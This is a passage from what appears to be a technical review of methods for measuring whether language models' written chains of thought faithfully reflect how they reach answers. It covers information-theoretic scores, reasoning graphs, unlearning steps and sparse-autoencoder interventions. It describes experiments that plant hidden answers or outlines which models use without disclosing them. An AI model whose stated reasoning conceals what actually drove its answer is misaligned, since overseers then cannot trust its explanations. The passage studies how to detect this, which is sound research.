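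Completeness is too strict because it requires the reasoning to screen off the answer from the whole prompt. Suppose a model writes, "The Nile is about 6,650 km long and the Rhine about 1,230 km." The answer is yes if the question was whether the Nile is longer, and no if it was whether the Rhine is longer. If both questions are equally likely, $I(X; Y \mid R)$ is 0.69 nats, the worst possible value for a yes/no answer. Yet the model used exactly the facts it wrote down, and a reader who knew the question could work out the answer from them.

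*CASE* defines faithfulness as the strict requirement and enforces it when the model answers, by blocking attention from the answer to the prompt. It still has to leave the answer options visible in multiple-choice tasks, because "B" means nothing without them, and it leaves the proposition visible in true/false tasks.

One of its tests keeps the reasoning but replaces the question, then measures how often the answer changes. Fewer changes count as more faithful. For Llama-3.1-8B, the full method cut this rate from 35.8% to 0.2% on easy multiple-choice science questions. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, the rate rose from 38.2% to 48.0%. Some of those answer changes may be legitimate, since the same facts can support a different answer to a new question.

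When a model consults the prompt to answer, it can also mislead the reader about where the answer came from. For example, the written calculation might end in 6%, but the model answers 7.2% because it redid the sum without showing the work. This case is scored like the question about rivers, because in both the prompt affects the answer once the reasoning is fixed.

A narrower requirement would split the prompt into the question $Q$ and everything else, $S$, and ask only that

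$$I(S; Y \mid Q, R) \approx 0.$$

This would still detect a silent hint and let the model check the question. But someone would have to decide for each task which parts of the prompt belong to the question, so the scores would no longer apply unchanged to every task. A model could also work out its answer from the question and ignore its reasoning without violating the requirement, so necessity would have to detect that case. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) makes a related distinction within the reasoning itself, separating each step's dependence on the earlier steps that support its meaning from its dependence on anything else.

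## Splitting the model's dependence across a graph of reasoning steps

In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei turn this distinction between supporting steps and other earlier text into a score. They also measure how much of the model's dependence is on steps that lead to the answer. Each piece of reasoning gets two percentages, one for unfaithfulness and one for inefficiency.

### Drawing the graph

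One of their examples asks for $f(0)$, given that $f(x) + f(2x) + f(2-x) + f(x+1) = x$ for every $x$. The open model Qwen3-30B-A3B answered in five steps:

1. Setting $x = 0$ gives $2f(0) + f(1) + f(2) = 0$.
2. Setting $x = 1$ gives $2f(1) + 2f(2) = 1$.
3. Setting $x = 2$ gives an equation that includes $f(3)$ and $f(4)$.
4. Setting $x = -1$ gives an equation that includes $f(-1)$ and $f(-2)$.
5. Combining steps 1 and 2 gives $f(0) = -1/4$.

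The semantic reasoning graph links each step and the answer to its support. A support is a set of earlier steps from which the new step follows, given the question, but only if every member is present. Here step 5 has the support {1, 2}, the answer has the support {5}, and the first four steps need no support beyond the question. Steps 3 and 4 are off-path because no chain of links connects them to the answer.

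Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reads the question and the steps and lists what supports each step. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Liu and colleagues compared its graphs with those from GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The overlap between any two models' links had an average F1 score of 0.92 to 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. This agreement is good, but all three models could make the same mistake.

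Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, had used almost the same definition to help find errors in solutions. Two of them checked 71 samples of a model's premise annotations and disagreed with four, typically because the model had listed too many premises. An extra premise does little harm in their work because a checker can still verify the step. But in Liu and colleagues' graph, an extra link can make reasoning look more faithful by adding to a step's support, and more efficient by connecting an off-path step to the answer.

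The definition also requires a step to be "locally derivable" from its support and the question, but Liu and colleagues don't define "locally". Without a limit on the size of an inference, no correct step would need any support, because the answer to a mathematics problem always follows from the problem itself. Their extraction prompt avoids this problem by telling DeepSeek to include earlier results that the new step uses. This is workable, but it is a different criterion from minimality.

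### Deriving the four parts

Write $q$ for the question, $A_1, \dots, A_n$ for the steps and $Y$ for the answer. The model writes each step with everything before it in view, so the probability of the whole response is

$$p^F = p(Y \mid q, A_{\le n}) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(A_i \mid q, A_{<i}).$$

For comparison, let $p^B$ be the distribution in which each step and the answer depend on the question alone:

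$$p^B = p(Y \mid q) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(A_i \mid q).$$

The KL divergence between them is the average logarithm of their ratio. Since both are products, the logarithm is a sum with one term for each step and one for the answer, and the average of each term is a mutual information:

$$D = D_{\text{KL}}(p^F \,\|\, p^B) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_i; A_{<i} \mid q) + I(Y; A_{\le n} \mid q).$$

$D$ is the model's total dependence on its earlier steps. To split it, let $v$ be any step or the answer, $h_v$ everything written before it, and $\sigma_v$ its support. The chain rule for mutual information gives

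$$I(v; h_v \mid q) = I(v; \sigma_v \mid q) + I(v;\, h_v \setminus \sigma_v \mid q, \sigma_v).$$

The first term on the right is the dependence within the support. The second is the dependence beyond it, meaning what the rest of the earlier text adds once the support is known. Summing each term separately over the vertices that reach the answer ("on", which includes the answer itself) and over the off-path steps ("off") gives the four parts:

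$$D = D_{\text{beyond}}^{\text{on}} + D_{\text{beyond}}^{\text{off}} + D_{\text{within}}^{\text{on}} + D_{\text{within}}^{\text{off}}.$$

Liu and colleagues reach the same split by removing dependence from $p^F$ in four stages until only $p^B$ is left, with each stage removing one part. The two scores are shares of the total:

$$\text{unfaithful share} = \frac{D_{\text{beyond}}^{\text{on}} + D_{\text{beyond}}^{\text{off}}}{D}, \qquad \text{inefficient share} = \frac{D_{\text{beyond}}^{\text{off}} + D_{\text{within}}^{\text{off}}}{D}.$$

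Suppose the parts have these values, in nats:

| | Steps that reach the answer, and the answer | Off-path steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond the support | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Within the support | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Total | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The unfaithful share is 0.4/2.0, or 20%, and the inefficient share is 0.5/2.0, or 25%. The 0.1 counts towards both shares. The 0.4 in the off-path column is faithful but inefficient, because the model took a detour and the text shows it.

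The chain rule attributes dependence to the support first, which favours the model. If two earlier steps both contain the number 25 and only one is in the support, the step outside the support adds nothing once the support is known, so the dependence counts as faithful even if the model took the number from that step.

### Scoring a single response

Mutual information is an average over all the responses a model might write. To score one response $\tau$, Liu and colleagues go through it token by token. For a step or answer $v$ with tokens $v_1, v_2, \dots$,

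$$D_{\text{beyond},v}^{\tau} = \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid q, h_v, v_{<t}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid q, \sigma_v, v_{<t})\big),$$

$$D_{\text{within},v}^{\tau} = \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid q, \sigma_v, v_{<t}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid q, v_{<t})\big).$$

The first quantity compares the model's next-token probabilities given all the earlier text with those given only the support. The second compares the probabilities given only the support with those given no earlier steps. The averages of these quantities over responses drawn from the model equal the corresponding mutual informations, so the four parts computed for single responses average to the four population values.

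The population's unfaithful share is the average amount beyond the support divided by the average total, not the average of the responses' shares. If two equally likely responses each have 0.1 nats beyond the support, out of totals of 0.2 and 2.0 nats, their unfaithful shares are 50% and 5%, which average 27.5%. The population share is 0.2/2.2, or about 9%.

The averaging result also treats the graph as fixed, but a second attempt at a question may produce different steps and links. Computing the exact distribution with some steps removed would require averaging over everything those steps could have contained. Liu and colleagues approximate it by deleting the steps and running the model on the shortened context. So the decomposition holds exactly for the distributions in the definition, but the published numbers are approximations with an unknown error.

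Shortening the context can make a token seem to depend on earlier text when it doesn't. Suppose a model gives a token a probability of 90% with all the earlier text, 90% with none of it, and 50% with only the support, because the gap in the text disrupts its prediction. The earlier text as a whole makes no difference to the token's probability, but the two divergences are 0.37 and 0.51. Since the method defines a response's total as the sum of its measured parts, the total is 0.88.

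Another of their examples has real values. Qwen3-30B-A3B finds the area of a circle from its equation in four steps, each supported by the one before.

| Vertex | Beyond the support (nats) | Within the support (nats) | Unfaithful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2, complete the square | 0 | 63.6 | 0% |
| Step 3, find the radius | 3.77 | 25.0 | 13.1% |
| Step 4, compute the area | 2.77 | 39.8 | 6.5% |
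| Answer | about 0.000001 | 4.17 | almost 0% |
| Whole response | 6.54 | 133 | 4.7% |

The answer accounts for only 3% of the total, so the score for the whole response mostly reflects the intermediate text. Step 2 scores zero because the only text before it is its support. For the same reason, a model that writes a single block of reasoning and then an answer based on it would always have an unfaithful share of 0%, however misleading the reasoning. The prompts in these experiments asked for 3 to 10 steps where possible, but anyone comparing models that divide their reasoning differently would have to control for this.

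### Planting hidden information

Liu and colleagues tested the scores on MATH, a harder dataset called Omni-MATH-2, and 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs. They used 2,000 to 2,500 questions from each dataset and five open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, but did not run every model on every dataset.

To create hidden dependence, they took a model's original response and asked the question again with private information added. The model could use the information but must not reveal it. In one version, an expert endorsed the model's own original answer. In another, the model received the subgoals of its original response as an outline. They expected the planted answer to raise the unfaithful share of the answer, and the outline to raise that of the whole response. Qwen3-30B-A3B behaved as they expected:

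| Dataset | Unfaithful share of | Original prompt | Planted answer | Planted outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Answer | 3.1% | 5.0% | 3.4% |
| MATH | Whole response | 17.7% | 17.2% | 18.9% |
| Omni-MATH-2 | Answer | 2.9% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| Omni-MATH-2 | Whole response | 19.7% | 19.6% | 20.5% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Answer | 5.5% | 7.7% | 6.1% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Whole response | 26.0% | 24.2% | 32.8% |

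The pattern is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the model had already reached the planted answer without help, so we can't tell from its output whether it used the plant. The scores also condition on the prompt throughout, so they leave out information that goes straight from the prompt to the answer, which the information-flow scores measure. A planted answer could still raise the share by making the support less necessary. If an answer has 0.02 nats of dependence beyond its support and 0.60 within it, the share is 3.2%. If the plant lets the model predict the answer without the support, the 0.60 might fall to 0.38, and the share would rise to 5.0% even though the dependence beyond the support hadn't changed. Liu and colleagues report only the shares for these tests, so it isn't clear which of the two quantities changed.

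In a third version, the expert declared the original answer wrong, and the test included only cases in which the model then changed its answer. This is a better test because the expert's statement very probably had an effect. For Ministral-3-8B on 2WikiMultiHopQA, the unfaithful share rose from 14.8% to 32.6% for the answer and from 22.1% to 32.1% for the whole response. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on MATH, the unfaithful share of the answer went from 0.8% to 1.3%, a change well within the standard errors.

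The absolute values depend on the format and the extractor. When Qwen3-30B-A3B could lay out its reasoning freely instead of in numbered steps, the answer's share on MATH was 9.2% without a planted answer and 18.5% with one. Changing the extractor moved the whole-response share from 19.2% to 20.9%, a larger change than the planted outline caused on MATH. Scores are therefore comparable only when they come from the same extractor and format.

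For inefficiency, the model was told either to avoid unnecessary reasoning or to expand on its earlier off-path steps. On MATH, the inefficient share fell from 35.6% to 17.7% with the first instruction and rose to 48.5% with the second. Selection can't explain the rise, but it may explain part of the fall, because the comparison covers only questions on which the original response had off-path steps. The average over all the original responses was about 8%, so almost any new prompt would probably have lowered the figure.

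### Unfaithfulness and uncertainty

Answers with a larger unfaithful share tended to be less certain. The rank correlation between this share and the entropy of the answer tokens was positive for every model and dataset, ranging from 0.33 to 0.80. The correlation between entropy and the amount of dependence beyond the support ranged from 0.48 to 0.88. The unfaithful share for the whole response had little correlation with the answer's entropy, and neither share was consistently related to whether the answer was correct.

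Some of this link probably comes from how the divergence is calculated. As with the KL scores in the previous section, the same shift in log-odds gives a much smaller divergence when the answer is nearly certain, so uncertain answers look more dependent on text outside their support.

The arithmetic doesn't explain the pattern earlier in the reasoning. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, the correlation between a step's unfaithful share and its own entropy was 0.39 at the answer, 0.11 one link before it, and −0.48 four or more links before it. Liu and colleagues report this reversal without explaining it. The correlation at the answer also complicates the test in which an expert rejects the model's answer. When the model has just changed its answer, the new one may have higher entropy, which could raise the unfaithful share by itself.

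### Fine-tuning for the two shares

Both training methods start from rejection sampling fine-tuning. The model writes one response to each problem, a checker keeps the responses with correct answers, and the model trains on them. Computing the shares during training would take a lot of compute, so Liu and colleagues use substitutes.

For faithfulness, they maximise a weighted average of two log-probabilities of each kept response,

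$$(1-\alpha)\ln p^F(\tau \mid q) + \alpha \ln p^H(\tau \mid q),$$

where $p^H$ lets each step and the answer see only its support. This rewards the model for writing steps that are predictable from what justifies them. They prove that for small $\alpha$ the objective is close to ordinary training with a penalty of $\alpha$ times the dependence beyond the support. The proof assumes that responses have a maximum length and that removing text never changes a token's probability by more than a fixed factor. In the experiments $\alpha$ was between 0.0005 and 0.005, and the effect was tiny:

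| Model and dataset | Unfaithful share before training | After standard training | After faithfulness training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 17.3% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, Omni-MATH-2 | 22.1% | 22.1% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, MATH | 19.3% | 19.4% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 27.9% | 27.6% | 27.5% |
| Ministral-3-3B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 27.4% | 22.0% | 21.7% |

All five results are better than standard training, but each by less than one standard error. On MATH, Qwen3-4B was less faithful by this measure after training than before. At the highest learning rate Liu and colleagues tried, raising $\alpha$ made its share worse. They call the improvements relatively modest.

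Training for efficiency is simpler and works better. It deletes the off-path steps from the kept responses and trains on what is left. On MATH, Qwen3-4B's inefficient share was 13.3% before training, 16.8% after standard training and 10.0% after efficiency training. Accuracy was the same after either kind of training. The theorem behind the method bounds the average inefficient share by a KL divergence between the shortened responses and the model's own. A share can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative whenever the divergence is above 1 nat. Responses of hundreds of tokens can easily exceed that, so the measured fall is better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

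Combining the two methods brought the unfaithful share of Qwen3-4B on MATH down to 18.3%, still above its starting point.

### Should everything beyond the support count as unfaithful?

In the $f(0)$ example, step 3 sets $x = 2$ after the model has tried 0 and 1. Those attempts surely influenced the choice, but the resulting equation follows from the question alone, so the step has no support and all its dependence counts as unfaithful. The same is true of step 4. Together, the two steps account for 32% of the response's total dependence, so at least that much counts as unfaithful, although nothing in the text misleads the reader.

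This sort of dependence may be common. *Thought Anchors* (2025) reports that the sentences that most influence later reasoning typically plan or backtrack, and such sentences are seldom premises of what follows. *ReasoningFlow* (2025) criticises premise-and-conclusion graphs because they cannot represent other relations, such as one step checking another. A later paper with the same name, *ReasoningFlow* (2026), compared relations read from the text with dependence measured by masking attention. For the model QwQ-32B on competition problems, the measured dependence predicted the textual relations no better than linking each step to its nearest neighbours did.

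Checks create a similar problem for the inefficient share. When the experimenters asked for more exploration of the $f(0)$ problem, the model added a step testing whether $-1/4$ was consistent with its other equations. The extractor marked this step as off-path because the answer isn't derived from it. But a failed check might have changed the answer, so calling the step inefficient seems wrong.

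Even irrelevant text affects a model's predictions. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) put a single random word, such as "Promotion", before a question about the colour of mangoes, and language models then gave that word a higher probability as the answer. Such increases could be 10- to 100-fold across their tests, usually from a very low starting point. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) finds the same effect for whole sentences. A rise from 0.01% to 1% adds about 0.036 nats at one token. A hundred such tokens would add 3.6 nats, about as much as step 3 of the circle problem had beyond its support. The effect is unlikely to be that strong at every token, but it makes zero an unrealistic standard for any chain with several steps.

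Some influences outside the support still matter. If a model writes early on that the answer is probably 12 and this guess then skews its later arithmetic, the stated argument leaves out that influence. Reusing the letter $r$ for a radius is also an influence, but it doesn't help explain why the model reached its answer. The score adds the two together, even though only the guess makes the explanation unfaithful in the sense of misrepresenting what produced the answer.

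Liu and colleagues leave fixed labels such as "Step 1" and "Result:" out of the calculation so that the template doesn't count as dependence. One could extend this by rewording the text outside the support, changing the notation but not the content, and measuring how much the model's probabilities change. This would estimate how much of the dependence is due to wording, but it wouldn't separate planning from hidden bias, because both remain after rewording.

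## Intervening on the model's weights and internal states

Like most of the earlier tests, the scores for reasoning graphs change the text a model reads, not the model itself. But a model can often make up for missing text. Suppose a model has to name a characteristic that people are not born with, and it writes "Skills come from experience" before answering "skills". If an experimenter deletes that sentence, the model will probably still answer "skills", because it can recall the fact from its weights. A deletion test would then count the sentence as unused, even if the model had relied on that fact. Corrupting the sentence has a different flaw, because the model may follow the false version instead of whatever it would otherwise have used.

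*Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori et al., 2025) uses the term "contextual faithfulness" for what such tests measure. Its own method, FUR, is meant to measure "parametric faithfulness", which is whether the written reasoning reflects knowledge that the model stores in its weights (its parameters) and uses to answer. FUR makes the model forget the content of one reasoning step and checks whether the answer changes.

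### Making a model forget one step

FUR works as follows:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question twice, once directly and once after writing a chain of thought. FUR uses the question only if the two answers match.
2. A program splits the reasoning into sentences and treats each sentence as a step.
3. Further training makes the model less likely to write the content words of one step (its nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers). Training against every word often damaged the model's ability to write reasoning at all. The training lasts five rounds and changes one weight matrix per layer, in a part of the network that earlier research had linked to stored facts. A penalty discourages changes to the model's predictions on four steps from other questions.
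4. The altered model answers the original question directly, with no reasoning in view. The experimenters then return to the original model and repeat the process for the next step.

Let $y$ be the original answer and $p(y)$ its probability. Let $y^{(i)}$ be the answer after the model has forgotten step $i$, and $p^{(i)}(y)$ the probability that the altered model gives to the original answer. The binary and continuous scores are

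$$\text{FF-hard} = \mathbb{1}\left[\,y^{(i)} \neq y \text{ for some } i\,\right], \qquad \text{FF-soft}_i = p(y) - p^{(i)}(y).$$

FF-hard applies to a whole chain of thought and FF-soft to a single step. If forgetting a step lowers the probability of the answer from 80% to 30%, that step's FF-soft is 0.50. FF-soft is negative when forgetting a step makes the original answer more likely, as happens in one of Tutek and colleagues' examples, although they give its range as 0 to 1.

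*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* adds a graded score for whole chains, which is the share of steps whose removal changes the answer. This is still a pass rate, but over steps instead of questions. It also penalises background, since adding nine sentences of context to a chain that states only the decisive fact lowers its score from 1 to 0.1.

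### Results, and what else the model forgets

Tutek and colleagues compared FUR with Lanham and colleagues' mistake test on four open models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters, using up to 250 questions from each of four datasets. Each cell gives the percentage of chains that FUR counted as faithful, followed by the percentage for the mistake test.

| Model | ARC-Challenge (science) | OpenbookQA (science) | Sports | StrategyQA (yes/no) |
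|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 40 / 16 | 44 / 18 | 29 / 30 | 31 / 32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64 / 31 | 69 / 46 | 65 / 65 | 71 / 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 40 / 32 | 60 / 36 | 45 / 37 | 48 / 30 |
| Phi-3 mini | 39 / 28 | 46 / 38 | 54 / 52 | 22 / 50 |

FUR gave the higher figure in 12 of the 16 cases, and Tutek and colleagues suggest that text-based tests may underestimate faithfulness. The comparison would mean more if the two interventions were equally strong, but FUR's strength depends on a training setting that the experimenters choose. In trials on 30 StrategyQA questions, Llama 3 8B could look almost entirely unfaithful or almost entirely faithful:

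| Fall in the probability of the forgotten step | Answers unchanged on other questions | Chains counted as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 99.2% | 6.7% |
| 16.0% | 98.2% | 10.0% |
| 39.4% | 94.8% | 33.3% |
| 69.5% | 78.9% | 86.7% |
| 80.6% | 59.5% | 96.7% |

Across models and datasets, the score correlated at about 0.93 with how thoroughly the model had forgotten the step. Tutek and colleagues take this as a sign that the chains are generally faithful. The correlation could equally reflect growing damage to the model, because in the last row the model also changes its answers to about 40% of unrelated questions.

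They limit the damage by choosing the strongest setting at which, on average, about one in 20 answers to other questions changes. In the main experiment, 94.8% to 99.5% of those answers stayed the same, and scores on the general exam questions of MMLU fell by at most 0.3 points. These checks rule out wholesale damage. But FF-hard needs only one step to change the answer, so small accidents add up. Forgetting a StrategyQA step changed 4.3% of Llama 3 8B's answers to other questions, and a chain on that dataset has 8.5 steps on average. If the accidents were independent, at least one would occur in

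$$1 - 0.957^{8.5} \approx 31\%$$

of chains, which is the model's entire FUR score. That is probably an overestimate, because the same few uncertain questions are likely to change again and again.

Results for single steps are more convincing, because forgetting a step affects the question it came from far more than it affects others. On StrategyQA, forgetting a step changed Llama 3 8B's answer to the question that step came from in 14% of cases, compared with 4.3% for other questions. On ARC-Challenge, the figures were 20% and 1.7%. The comparison slightly favors FUR, because the figures for other questions are averages over all five rounds of training, including the mild early ones. But some of the other questions may also depend on the forgotten fact, which would bias the comparison the other way.

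It is less clear that the training removes a fact from the model. The check for this measures how likely the model is to write the original sentence, and the model could still be able to express the same fact in other words. The published formula multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in a step, so small changes accumulate. If each token in a 20-token sentence becomes 3% less likely, the sentence becomes about 46% less likely. Steps that state the answer are also a problem, because training a model not to write "so the answer is skills" may lower the probability of "skills" directly, whether or not the earlier sentences describe what led to the answer.

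Tutek and colleagues call their score a lower bound on faithfulness, provided that the changed answers come from valid interventions. The score can be too low because an answer may stay the same when the unlearning failed or the model had another way to reach it, even if the reasoning was faithful. If the score includes accidental changes, it can also be too high, so it is not a bound in either direction.

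They also checked whether the altered models wrote different reasoning. A judge model classified the new reasoning as supporting a different answer in 67% to 94% of cases. However, they selected only cases in which the altered model already gave a new answer both with and without reasoning, so most of the agreement was to be expected.

In a separate study, 15 volunteers rated how well 100 steps supported the model's answer. The ratings had a correlation of only 0.15 with FF-soft, or 0.27 after excluding the steps whose removal made the answer more likely. If FF-soft is roughly right, people can't identify the steps that matter to a model by reading them.

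### Finding the concepts that two answers share

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, published in September 2026, leave the weights unchanged and intervene on the model's internal state, the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained separately for each layer, rewrites this list $\mathbf{r}$ as a much longer list $\mathbf{a}$ whose entries are nearly all zero, and then approximately reconstructs the original:

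$$\mathbf{a} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{r} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{r}} = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. For Gemma 2 2B, 2,304 numbers become about 16,000, of which around 70 are nonzero. Researchers call the entries features. Many respond to a recognisable topic or kind of text, so Wang and colleagues treat each one as a concept.

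They run the model twice on each question, once to answer directly and once with its own chain of thought in view. They then compare the model's internal states from the two runs at the position where it is about to give its answer. They don't extract concepts from the written reasoning.

Let $\mathbf{a}^d$ and $\mathbf{a}^c$ be the features in the direct pass and the chain-of-thought pass, and let $S_d$ and $S_c$ be the sets of active features. Three scores measure how similar the passes are:

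$$\text{CC-SAE} = \frac{\mathbf{a}^d \cdot \mathbf{a}^c}{\|\mathbf{a}^d\|\,\|\mathbf{a}^c\|}, \qquad \text{Jaccard} = \frac{|S_d \cap S_c|}{|S_d \cup S_c|}, \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{\sum_{j \in S_d} a^c_j}{\sum_{j \in S_d} a^d_j}.$$

If four features have strengths $(2, 1, 1, 0)$ in the direct pass and $(2, 1, 0, 1)$ with reasoning, CC-SAE is 5/6 (0.83), Jaccard is 2/4 (0.50), and recall is 3/4 (0.75).

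A fourth score, $\Delta p$, tests whether the shared features affect the answer. The experimenters subtract the contribution of the features in $S_d \cap S_c$ from the direct pass's state, which gives a new state $\mathbf{r}'$, and let the model finish its answer $\hat{y}$:

$$\Delta p = P(\hat{y} \mid \mathbf{r}) - P(\hat{y} \mid \mathbf{r}').$$

If the probability of the answer falls from 0.90 to 0.30, $\Delta p$ is 0.60. Wang and colleagues describe their scores as running from 0 to 1, with higher values indicating greater faithfulness. CC-SAE and Jaccard stay within that range, but Recall and $\Delta p$ can fall outside it. Doubling the strengths in the second pass of the example would give a Recall of 1.5, and $\Delta p$ is negative if removing the shared features makes the answer more likely.

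### Results for five models

Wang and colleagues tested five open models on three multiple-choice datasets and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As with FUR, they used only questions that a model answered the same way with and without reasoning. The table gives $\Delta p$ averaged over layers.

| Model | LogiQA (logic) | OpenbookQA | ARC-Easy (science) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
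| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.17 |

Similarity between the passes predicted $\Delta p$ poorly. Llama's CC-SAE on LogiQA averaged 0.91, yet removing the shared features lowered the probability of its answer by only 0.15. Over all models and datasets, an answer with above-median CC-SAE had a 54% chance of an above-median $\Delta p$, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. A feature can be active in both passes without the answer depending on it, and only an intervention can show whether the answer does.

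The choice of layer also affects the results. Most models had their highest $\Delta p$ in the middle to late layers, and Llama's varied by up to 0.3 between neighbouring layers. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting either the best layer or the average over layers. On ARC-Easy, Llama scores higher than Gemma 2 2B at the best layer (0.81 against 0.62) but lower on average (0.37 against 0.48), so the models' ranking depends on which of the two is reported.

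They conclude that larger models in a family are generally more faithful. The raw scores rise with size, but $\Delta p$ can't exceed the answer's original probability, so it can be larger when the model is more confident. One way to correct for this is to divide $\Delta p$ by the effect of removing all the features active in the direct pass. They report this ratio for the chain-of-thought pass on the multiple-choice sets. For the smaller and larger Qwen models, it is 0.90 and 0.96 on LogiQA, 0.94 and 0.94 on OpenbookQA, and 0.93 and 0.94 on ARC-Easy. The two Gemma models differ by at most 0.01. The ratios are noisy, but they give little reason to think that size makes reasoning more faithful.

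### What the shared features represent

Several controls support $\Delta p$ as a measure of influence. Removing the same number of randomly chosen features that were active in only one pass usually had a much smaller effect than removing the shared features, though for Llama on ARC-Easy it was still 0.20, compared with 0.37 for the shared features. Autoencoders with more features or fewer active ones gave similar scores. Removing the strongest features in the direct pass, whether or not they were shared, had about the same effect as removing the shared ones. Wang and colleagues count this in favour of the shared features, but it leaves open whether being shared with the reasoning matters beyond a feature's strength.

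Some shared features have little to do with the particular question. Wang and colleagues identified those that appeared in the shared set for more than 90% of questions, and repeated the test with these features left in place. The full effect remained in the Qwen models, but it fell to 30% of its original size for Llama on LogiQA and to 49% for Gemma 2 9B. Much of the effect in those two cases may come from features that respond to multiple-choice questions in general.

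The shared features may also encode the answer itself. Both passes are about to produce the same answer, so their internal states must share something that leads to it. Removing whatever represents "answer B next" would lower the probability of B even if the written reasoning were irrelevant. To check for this, Wang and colleagues gave the model each answer letter on its own and noted which features became active. Leaving those features in place kept 99.7% of the effect. But the features active when a model reads an isolated B may differ from those active when it is about to write one, so this check doesn't rule out the possibility. A better control would replace the chain of thought with an irrelevant text ending in the same answer. If $\Delta p$ stayed as high, it would not be measuring the content of the reasoning.

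An autoencoder can also miss concepts or combine them. For Qwen3 1.7B on LogiQA, the reconstruction missed between 1% and 18% of the variation in the internal state, depending on the layer. Another language model labels each feature by summarising the passages where the feature is most active. For a question about Chinese folk art, the labels include "Specialized compound nouns" and formal examination-style text, which are hardly reasons for an answer. A feature's label may be wrong even when $\Delta p$ establishes that the feature affects the answer.

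### Is this firmer ground?

The best argument for these methods is that they act on the model's computation and not only on its text. This partly answers Parcalabescu and Frank's objection to text-based tests, because changing the weights or internal state can in principle distinguish two processes that give the same outputs. FUR's results for single steps are evidence of this kind, because the model had no reasoning in its context and forgetting a step had the largest effect on the question that step came from.

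Both methods act on the model's computation, but they can miss the relevant part of it. $\Delta p$ intervenes only where the model answers, so it can't show whether a shared feature came from the reasoning or directly from the question. FUR can erase only what the reasoning states, so if a hidden hint decided the answer and the reasoning never mentioned it, FUR has no sentence to work on. *Investigating the Interplay* also notes this limit. The two methods also may not measure the same thing, since their scores had a correlation of only 0.25 in a small comparison using Llama 3.1 8B on LogiQA.

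Both methods also exclude every question on which reasoning changed the answer. Tutek and colleagues do this because the model might otherwise use different reasoning in the two conditions. They chose factual questions partly because facts are easier to unlearn than arithmetic. The excluded cases include long calculations that a model can't do without writing them down, where the written steps are most likely to have produced the answer.

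## Testing the metrics when the true reasoning is unknown

When two faithfulness metrics disagree, there is no record of the model's true reasoning to show which is right. Such disagreement is common. Zaman and Srivastava, who defend chains of thought that omit a planted hint, found that other metrics rated many of these chains as faithful, more than half of them in some models. A researcher can still test a metric by building pairs of explanations in which one is known to be more faithful than the other, and counting how often the metric ranks them correctly.

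### Diagnosticity

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, called this frequency diagnosticity. For a metric $\mathcal{F}$ and two explanations $u$ and $v$,

$$D(\mathcal{F}) = P(u \succ_{\mathcal{F}} v \mid u \succ v),$$

where $u \succ v$ means that $u$ really is more faithful and $u \succ_{\mathcal{F}} v$ means that the metric scores it higher. In practice, a metric earns 1 for each pair in the right order and 0 for each pair in the wrong order, and $D$ is the average. Zaman and Srivastava added half a point for a tie, so a metric that scores at random, or gives every explanation the same score, gets 0.5.

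Chan and colleagues worked with feature attributions and used random numbers as the unfaithful attributions. This test is easy because a random attribution is as likely to highlight "the" as "moving", so even a metric that measured only plausibility would pass. Choosing between two sensible explanations is much harder. The assumed order may also be wrong if the explanation compared with the random one comes from an ordinary attribution method, since Basu and Chakraborty found gradient attributions that did worse than random words. The approach hardly works for free text, because a string of random words isn't an explanation.

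### Giving a model known reasons

Zaman and Srivastava avoid random explanations by editing the facts stored in the model. Their method, Causal Diagnosticity, uses pairs of models like the earlier Berlin and London models, which both answer that Paris is not the capital of France. A metric passes if it scores the Berlin explanation above the London one when applied to the Berlin model.

They built four tasks on this pattern. In each, the two edited models should give the same answer for different reasons.

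| Task | Example question and answer | One model's reason | The other model's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactCheck | Is Rihanna a singer? No | She is a lawyer | She is a researcher |
| Analogy | Athens is to Greece as Paris is to what? France | Paris is the capital of France | Paris is a city in France (this model holds Lyon to be the capital) |
| Object counting | How many of apple, dog and grape are fruit? Two | Apple and grape | Dog and grape |
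| Multi-hop reasoning | Does Baldwin have more children than Eastwood? No | He has 3 and Eastwood has 7 | He has 4 and Eastwood has 7 |

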